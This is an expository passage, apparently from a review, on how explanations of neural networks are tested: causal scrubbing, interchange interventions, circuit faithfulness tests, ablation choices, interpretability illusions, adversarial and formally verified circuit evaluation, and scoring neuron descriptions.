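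*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer language model. On tokens where induction is useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of this difference, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35%.

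The team then refined the account in stages. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving four of the first-layer heads unscrubbed gave 91%, but left what those heads do almost entirely unexplained. In the final version, the team treated three of the four as if they attended only to the current token, and recovered 86%. Induction heads in this model therefore use more information than the standard account includes. The 86% is better evidence of understanding than the 91%, because the final version could have failed in more ways.

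### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly swaps activations that should mean the same thing, so the output should stay the same, whereas an interchange intervention swaps activations that should mean different things and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and a researcher thinks it first computes $s = a + b$, stores $s$ in certain activations and then adds $c$. She takes a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (7, 4, 5). In the proposed algorithm, $s$ is 3 for the base and 11 for the source, so setting $s$ to 11 during the base computation should change the output from 6 to $11 + 3 = 14$. To test this, she runs the network on the source, records the activations thought to store $s$, inserts them into the run on the base and checks whether the output is 14.

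| What the activations really hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | $11 + 3 = 14$ |
| Only $a$ | $7 + 2 + 3 = 12$ |
| $b + c$ | $1 + 9 = 10$ |
| The total | $16$ |
| Nothing that affects the output | $6$ |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For $n$ pairs of a base $x_i$ and a source $x'_i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,N\big(x_i;\, h \leftarrow h(x'_i)\big) = A\big(x_i;\, s \leftarrow s(x'_i)\big)\Big],$$

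where $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $h$ stands for the activations that are supposed to hold $s$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the activations hold only $a$, the false account predicts the right output whenever the base and the source have the same $b$. With $b$ drawn at random from 0 to 9, that happens in 10% of pairs. If the researcher had kept $b$ the same in every pair, the false account would have scored 100%.

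A variable rarely has its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They replace the coordinates assigned to $s$ and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $\phi$ to make these interventions succeed. The standard version restricts $\phi$ to linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations.

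### Testing published circuits

A circuit makes simpler claims than a full algorithm, and researchers had usually reported how faithful a circuit was without deciding what score would count as failure. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claims into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
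- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections that don't belong there. To measure the effect of a useless connection, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections.

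These tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

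| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing one of these tests is stronger evidence than passing it. Each test assumes that the circuit has the desired property and fails it only if the data contradict this, so a circuit can pass because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that did far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

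The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which was applied to whole heads. Shi and colleagues tested individual connections, and could remove about 20% of them from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections, and the other two passed against those with up to 30%. A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random sets came from the rest of the model, but the Python circuit failed when the sets could also include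 its own connections.

So these circuits are far from arbitrary, but none of the four from trained models meets the ideal. The knockout score is also in doubt, because knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

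That discrepancy is part of a wider problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit under varied test details. Its published score was 87% of the model's logit difference.

The scores depended on details of the ablation, some of them seemingly minor. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. The median was well over 100% in the version closest to the published hypothesis, which ablated connections and specified token positions as in the original circuit. In that version, the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from other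 prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. The number of prompts used to compute the averages affected the scores too.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.05$, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores, and that some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore average out to a score near 100%, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

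A case with a known answer shows why there may be no single correct ablation. A compiled Tracr model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which the model needs but which doesn't vary between inputs. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling leaves the information unchanged, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit defined by zeroing, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it, and they seemed to make mistakes. When all three were set to ablate connections and were tested against the circuit defined by resampling, they recovered it perfectly.

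Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 decides to output a name at all should ablate with zeros, while one who takes that for granted and wants to know how it picks the right name should ablate with averages. This is reasonable if researchers choose the ablation before they see the scores. It also means that a score such as "87% faithful" is incomplete without a description of the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so that researchers ablate connections to test a set of connections, and test a circuit limited to certain token positions only at those positions.

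### Waking a dormant pathway

Replacing a whole component is an imprecise way to test a claim about one variable, so researchers also replace only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable.

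Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit also holds $x$ but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0. We now patch along the direction $v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0)$, which combines these two unused units.

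Take a base input of 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). Along $v$, the base measures $1/\sqrt2$ and the source $5/\sqrt2$. Making the base match the source adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\,v = (2,\ 2,\ 0),$$

which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had replaced $h_3$. The first unit supplied the information about the source and the second supplied the route to the output. Patching either of them alone would have done nothing.

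Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched the hidden units of the eighth MLP, which had seemed unimportant to the circuit, and the residual stream just after it, which the name movers read. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

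| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the running list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The table also shows how to detect the problem. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the running list, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. If the rest of the direction carries the variable, removing the part that lies in those dimensions should make no difference. Removing that part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but very little in the running list. Another warning sign is that patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the complete activation had almost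 none.

The choice of score partly determines how misleading this is. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of predictions, so a researcher using interchange accuracy alone might have dismissed it. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components that each shifted the logit difference as much as this patch did would together change the prediction.

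In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, showing that it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit their paper with moving the field forward.

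The toy network partly supports this objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one, so the label depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the running list, which is harder to justify. One could also argue that the MLP does encode the position of the names, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Even if the MLP did encode position this way, the successful patch would not show that it normally influences the answer. Checking the whole component and the disconnected part is therefore worthwhile whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

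### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS trains its alignment map to make the interventions succeed, which raises the same worry as a powerful probe: the map may do the computing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, this worry is fully justified. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

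1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a flexible map can identify the input from the activations, calculate any variable the algorithm needs and put it in the chosen coordinates. The third assumption guarantees that, after the researcher changes that variable, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the predicted output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is then 100%, whatever the network was doing. Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

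Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm for the IOI task with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size at their random starting weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

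A second task presented two pairs of items and asked whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps aligned well with the early layers of a small trained network and much worse with the third. This difference seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results, but with non-linear maps all the layers aligned almost perfectly. Even on random networks, alignment exceeded 80% with the most complex map. However, alignment with an algorithm that copied the first item before computing the answer stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

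The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they cannot justify this choice formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

In the addition example, a linear map can give a misleading result. Suppose a layer holds $(a, b, c)$ and the network adds all three numbers in one step. The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ measures $a + b$. To raise this sum from 3 to 11 for the base input (1, 2, 3), the patch adds 4 to each of the first two numbers. This gives (5, 6, 3) and an output of 14, as predicted. The accuracy is 100%, although the network never computes $a + b$ as a separate step. By symmetry, algorithms that start with $b + c$ or $a + c$ would also score 100%.

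Testing on new kinds of input is a more promising check. Sutter and colleagues always measured accuracy on examples held out of training, and the non-linear maps passed. But accuracy was low when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. An ordinary data split had hidden the overfitting because the same names appeared in both the training and test sets.

Other remedies come from the debate about probes. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied control tasks to causal methods of this kind. Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, or run the same search on random networks, which would have exposed the perfect IOI alignments immediately. A control patch that carries the wrong value, like Eftekharizadeh's, is also useful. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network stores the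 variable linearly. Otherwise they advise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but they offer no general rule, and the debate about probes never settled that trade-off either.

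## What does a deliberate search for failures find?

Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps passed an ordinary test and failed only on sentences with unfamiliar names. Most scores for explanations are averages over inputs that were not chosen for difficulty, so a wrong explanation can score well. It may fail on inputs too rare to move the average, or its errors may cancel out. Inputs that the model handles correctly can also dominate the average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that many circuits closely reproduce a model's correct answers but fail to reproduce most of its errors.

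An adversarial rerun repeats a run of the network, or of the analysis, under conditions chosen to make the explanation fail. In an early example, Wang and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to search for knockouts that make the IOI circuit and the model behave differently. This tested completeness, which is a worst-case claim because it covers every possible knockout. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts the same standard.

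An opponent can keep the explanation fixed and search for inputs or replacement activations on which it fails. An opponent can also keep the inputs fixed and propose a rival explanation, or add detail to the existing one, to see whether the score holds up. People can also build a network specifically to mislead an explanation method.

### Three circuits on their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs that make circuits fail. They tested the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit and the docstring circuit, which comes from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by naming a function's next parameter. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs and formed all one million pairs. For each pair, they used the replacement to resample-ablate every connection outside the circuit.

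They compared the circuit's next-token probabilities $C$ with the model's probabilities $M$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)},$$

where the sum covers every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and it grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the model favours. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 1 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 37%, and a divergence of 5 would mean 0.7%.

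| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI inputs on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In the worst pair, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the model correctly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top predictions are "them" and "the".

Many of the worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this, because four involve a basketball and four of the six that fit use the same sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. Grouping all the pairs by object gives better support, since results for kisses and necklaces were especially bad in the highest percentiles. Results were also bad for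 some other objects and some combinations of object and place, and the study did not find a mechanism.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", which is not a parameter of the function it should be documenting. Therefore, something outside the circuit can pass parameter names to the output. The team could not statistically confirm any general pattern behind the docstring failures.

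The greater-than failures have a simpler explanation. The worst inputs contain a late year such as 1694, which leaves only 95 to 99 as valid completions, while the replacements always contain a year ending in 01, which allows almost any completion. The valid answers differ most in these cases, so any influence from the replacement distorts the circuit's output most. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top prediction matched the model's. The difference in valid answers explains where the divergence peaks, but a circuit that needed nothing from the rest of the model would not respond to the replacement year.

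The divergences reported for two of the ten worst IOI pairs, 13.50 and 13.35, also seem too high. In both pairs, the circuit's top prediction is the right name, which the model strongly favours as well. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that token, the divergence can hardly exceed 11, and it would probably be much lower. The team obtained the predictions by running the worst pairs again, and that run may have differed from the original. The exact maxima are somewhat uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

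### How many samples are enough?

Sampling can put a reliable limit on most inputs, if not all of them. Suppose we want a number that at least 99% of pairs stay below. The 99th percentile of our sample is a natural guess, but it will be too low about half the time. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a safety margin $\epsilon$ and use a slightly higher percentile of the sample. For $n$ independent pairs, a target percentile $p$ and the resulting bound $\hat x_p$, the chance that the bound is high enough is

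$$\Pr(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p) \le \lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n\rceil - 1\big),$$

where $x_p$ is the true percentile.

With $p = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, 1,049 independent pairs are enough for a 95% chance that the bound is not too low. Since $0.995 \times 1{,}049$ rounds up to 1,044, the bound is the 1,044th-smallest divergence, or the sixth-largest. It is too low only if five or fewer of the sampled pairs come from the worst 1% of the distribution. We expect about ten, and the chance of getting at most five is just under 5%.

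The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each input and each replacement appears in 1,000 of them. One odd replacement can produce many bad pairs, as the "file" function did. The team suggests treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which gives a 93% chance with the same margin.

None of this limits the true worst case. The bound allows the remaining 1% of pairs to be arbitrarily bad. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,049 pairs would miss a failure that affects one pair in 10,000. A million independent samples would almost certainly catch that failure, but about 90% of the time they would miss a failure that affects one pair in ten million.

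The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled. The IOI sentences had eight possible objects, such as a ring or a snack, so the results provide no evidence about sentences in which Mary gives away something else, such as a weapon.

### Is the test too harsh?

The original tests of these circuits used replacements that matched the input more closely. In the IOI task the replacement sentence kept the same place and object, in the docstring task only the parameter names changed, and in the greater-than task the event and the century stayed the same. Mixing unrelated pairs removes more information. For example, the object in an IOI sentence affects how likely words such as "them" are, and nobody had claimed that the IOI circuit handles those words.

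*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) objects more generally that running a small circuit alone pushes the model far from its normal operating conditions, so a failure may come from the test rather than the circuit. Removing a small part of an intact model disturbs it much less. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several complementary checks because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

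In defence of the mixed pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that no step in the published account of IOI depends on the place or the object. The replacements also still follow the task's template. But the team also tested a million pairs matched in the original way:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
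| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

So the objection accounts for most of the average divergence. The mean for IOI fell by a factor of almost nine, and the greater-than circuit follows the model closely even in its worst case. For the year 1520, for example, the model's top completion is 30 and the circuit's is 21, and both are valid. The greater-than circuit's failure in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test may reflect small differences that usually went in the same direction.

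The objection does not account for the worst IOI cases. In all ten failures that the team lists for matched pairs, the circuit names the person giving the object. When Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, for instance, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". The S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent this error. The predictions for these pairs also fit the reported divergences, while some of the predictions for the mixed pairs do not.

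These failures are rare, though. Each has a divergence above 5.5, while 99.99% of the matched pairs stayed below 5.4. The circuit can still teach us a good deal about how GPT-2 usually picks a name, but anyone relying on it for a safety guarantee cannot ignore the cases where it confidently gives the wrong one.

### A critic who adds detail

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* compares explanations of networks to arguments that, unlike mathematical proofs, can be overturned by later ones. The method's score depends on the network's average loss, so a false explanation can pass if its errors cancel out.

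Suppose the task is XOR, but the network returns its first input. A researcher claims that it returns the second. If that were right, we could replace the first input with anything without changing the output, as long as we kept the second. The table shows the average error on each input, first under that explanation and then after a critic has added a detail to it.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Original error | Error after swaps | Error with the critic's detail |
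|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The swaps make the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the false explanation reproduces the average error exactly. The critic then adds to the explanation that the first input also matters whenever the second is 0, which forbids swapping the first two rows. If the network ignored its first input, this addition would not change the average error. The error drops to 0.25, so the original explanation left something out.

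A false explanation can also make a network look better than it is. In a hypothetical game, a network must either guess an unpredictable bit or pass for no points. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round.

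Suppose a researcher claims that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. If the answer to a hard round is 1, the explanation permits a swap with any easy round in which the network guesses 1. Half the swaps are like this and earn 10 points each, so the average for hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. The overall average rises to about 2.6, because the swaps supply the right answers. A critic can expose this by adding that the type of round matters. Hard rounds can then be swapped only with other hard rounds, and the overall average falls back to 0.25.

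Adding detail does not expose every cancellation. For example, a network might add up a list of numbers but always overshoot by 2. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and a researcher wrongly claims that the network ignores it. When the researcher swaps the last number at random, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2. No added detail can change this average, because the increases and decreases balance exactly within any group of inputs that we may swap.

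A stricter opponent could choose the worst permitted swap each time. Always inserting a 1 would raise the average error to 3. Comparing the errors on individual inputs would also reveal the problem and is much easier.

In a real network, the critic may want to divide the computation differently from the original explanation. The two explanations might then have no shared structure that would allow them to be combined, and Redwood's researchers had no general solution to this problem. They also suspected that no efficient check could reject every false explanation.

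### Proving that no failure exists

Sampling and criticism can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved this for small image classifiers, within limited regions of inputs. They used a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a region. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs would never differ by more than a set tolerance.

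They searched for circuits by removing one component at a time for as long as the circuit still passed. One version of the search tested the circuit on sampled images, and the other required a proof for all small changes to those images. They then checked how often the circuits from the first version held up over the whole region:

| Task | Circuits from sampling that held up | Time with sampling | Time with proofs |
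|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with proofs all held up, as the proofs guaranteed, and were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons for digits compared with 13 for sampling. The low figures for sampling are probably partly due to the search itself, which keeps removing components until the circuit only just passes on the sampled images. A tiny change can then push it over the limit, so some of these failures may be small.

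Hadad and colleagues also let the replacement activations vary, with a verifier that considers every replacement that inputs in the chosen region could produce. This examines the worry about mixed pairs more systematically. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages held up in only 33% to 63% of cases. But verifiers can't yet handle the largest current models, and a proof about small changes to known images does not cover a new kind of image.

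In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider an opponent who edits the examples an algorithm uses to find the circuit. Their method runs the algorithm many times, each time leaving out a random selection of examples. It then decides whether each component belongs in the circuit by a vote across the runs, and leaves the component undecided if the vote is too close.

Suppose each run leaves out 90% of the examples, and we accept a component only if more than 90% of runs select it. If someone changes four examples, the probability that a run leaves out all four, and so is unaffected, is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The changes can therefore affect at most about 34% of runs, so more than 55% still select the component. Changing five examples could reduce that share to 49%, so a majority is guaranteed only for up to four changes.

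A stable circuit can still be wrong, because an algorithm that makes the same mistake on every set of examples would also produce a stable circuit. Anani and colleagues therefore tested the circuits' accuracy separately. On three tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI, and greater-than), their certified circuits in GPT-2 small used up to 80% fewer connections than the uncertified ones, with equal or better accuracy. For image classifiers, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures improved by up to 56%.

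## Does the explanation predict cases it was not built from?

Researchers can also test an explanation on cases they did not use to build it, without looking for the cases most likely to contradict it. These held-out tests guard against overfitting, but how strongly a pass supports the explanation depends on which cases the researchers held back.

| What they hold out | Example for the IOI circuit | Mistake it can reveal |
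|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs of the same kind | New sentences from the same templates | The circuit fits only the sentences used to find it |
| Inputs of another kind | Sentences with a different structure | The circuit depends on something the templates share |
| New interventions | A kind of ablation not used in the search | The circuit works only under one kind of damage |
| The model's mistakes | Sentences where GPT-2 names the giver | The circuit does the task, but not as GPT-2 does it |

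Fresh inputs of the same kind are the weakest test, because whatever misled the researcher in the first sample is usually present in the second. Suppose a true explanation and a false one make different predictions on a share $q$ of inputs. The false one will be right on about $1-q$ of any fresh sample, however large. If $q = 0.001$, it scores 99.9%, and the chance that the two explanations agree on all of 1,000 fresh inputs is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. On another kind of input, they might disagree half the time. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, for example, failed when tested on unfamiliar names.

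### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people pulling things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection suggests a clear explanation of the neuron, and new sentences from the same collection would probably have supported it.

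The team showed annotators groups of ten sentences without telling them whether these were the sentences that activated a neuron most or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random groups. But the patterns depended on the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the activations, which mix many neurons, seemed just as meaningful, with patterns in 82% of cases.

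Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster, which differs between collections. The annotators were often right that the sentences were alike, but the similarity came from the cluster rather than from anything the neuron detects in general.

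Some neurons do track something that holds across collections. Within any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent, but a researcher with one collection could not have known which trends would appear in the others.

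### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

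Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open, and an attention head in the second layer does this. They simplified the vectors that determine where this head attends, then ran the network again. With only four dimensions left, it still made almost exactly the same predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original network remained almost perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

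Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. When the head attended only to its highest-scoring bracket, the network matched the original on every test except the one with strings nested more deeply than in training. On those strings, the original was correct about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

The simplification could explain some of the network's mistakes, but only at depths that had occurred in training. At shallow depths, when the original or an eight-dimensional version failed, the head was usually attending to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. Beyond depth ten, the two versions failed in different ways.

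Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. They saw no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

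A likely reason for these gaps is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample. A feature that is rare in the sample accounts for little of that variation, so it can be lost even if the network needs it on other inputs. Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might help, although a weakly represented feature could still be lost. All the models were small, and the code experiments simplified one head at a time, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a whole circuit in a modern language model.

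### Scoring descriptions of neurons

A description of what a neuron responds to is also a prediction about how it will respond to new texts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations on ten texts, then measuring the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Five of the texts contained some of the neuron's strongest activations, and five were random.

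*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons. These descriptions had all scored at least 0.8, a level only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each neuron, Huang and colleagues collected sentences that fit the description and sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the cases that fit their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the cases that activated them fit the descriptions (the recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

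An example from the paper shows how such a description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five texts with strong activations all contain "2000", so they fit. The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of texts do, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

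If one text in a thousand is like this, the false description would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001", its precision is 50%.

Huang's team counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while Bills and colleagues said only that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The low recall is therefore a less serious problem, because many of the activations the descriptions missed may have been weak. The low precision is more serious, since even a weak response to "Thursday" would have counted as a correct prediction.

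The descriptions did worse at predicting the effects of new interventions. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation in "The year after 2023 is" with its value for another year should change the model's answer. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons had such causal effects, and they doubt that single neurons are the right unit to describe. Using groups of neurons with similar descriptions doesn't clearly solve the problem, since a probe on 16 of them had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe on 16 random neurons.

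Later researchers have mostly applied such scores to the features of sparse autoencoders. Features from Heap and colleagues' random transformers (2025) and Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders (2026) scored about as well as features from trained ones. The descriptions may still be accurate, but they show only when a feature is active, not whether training produced it or whether the network uses it.

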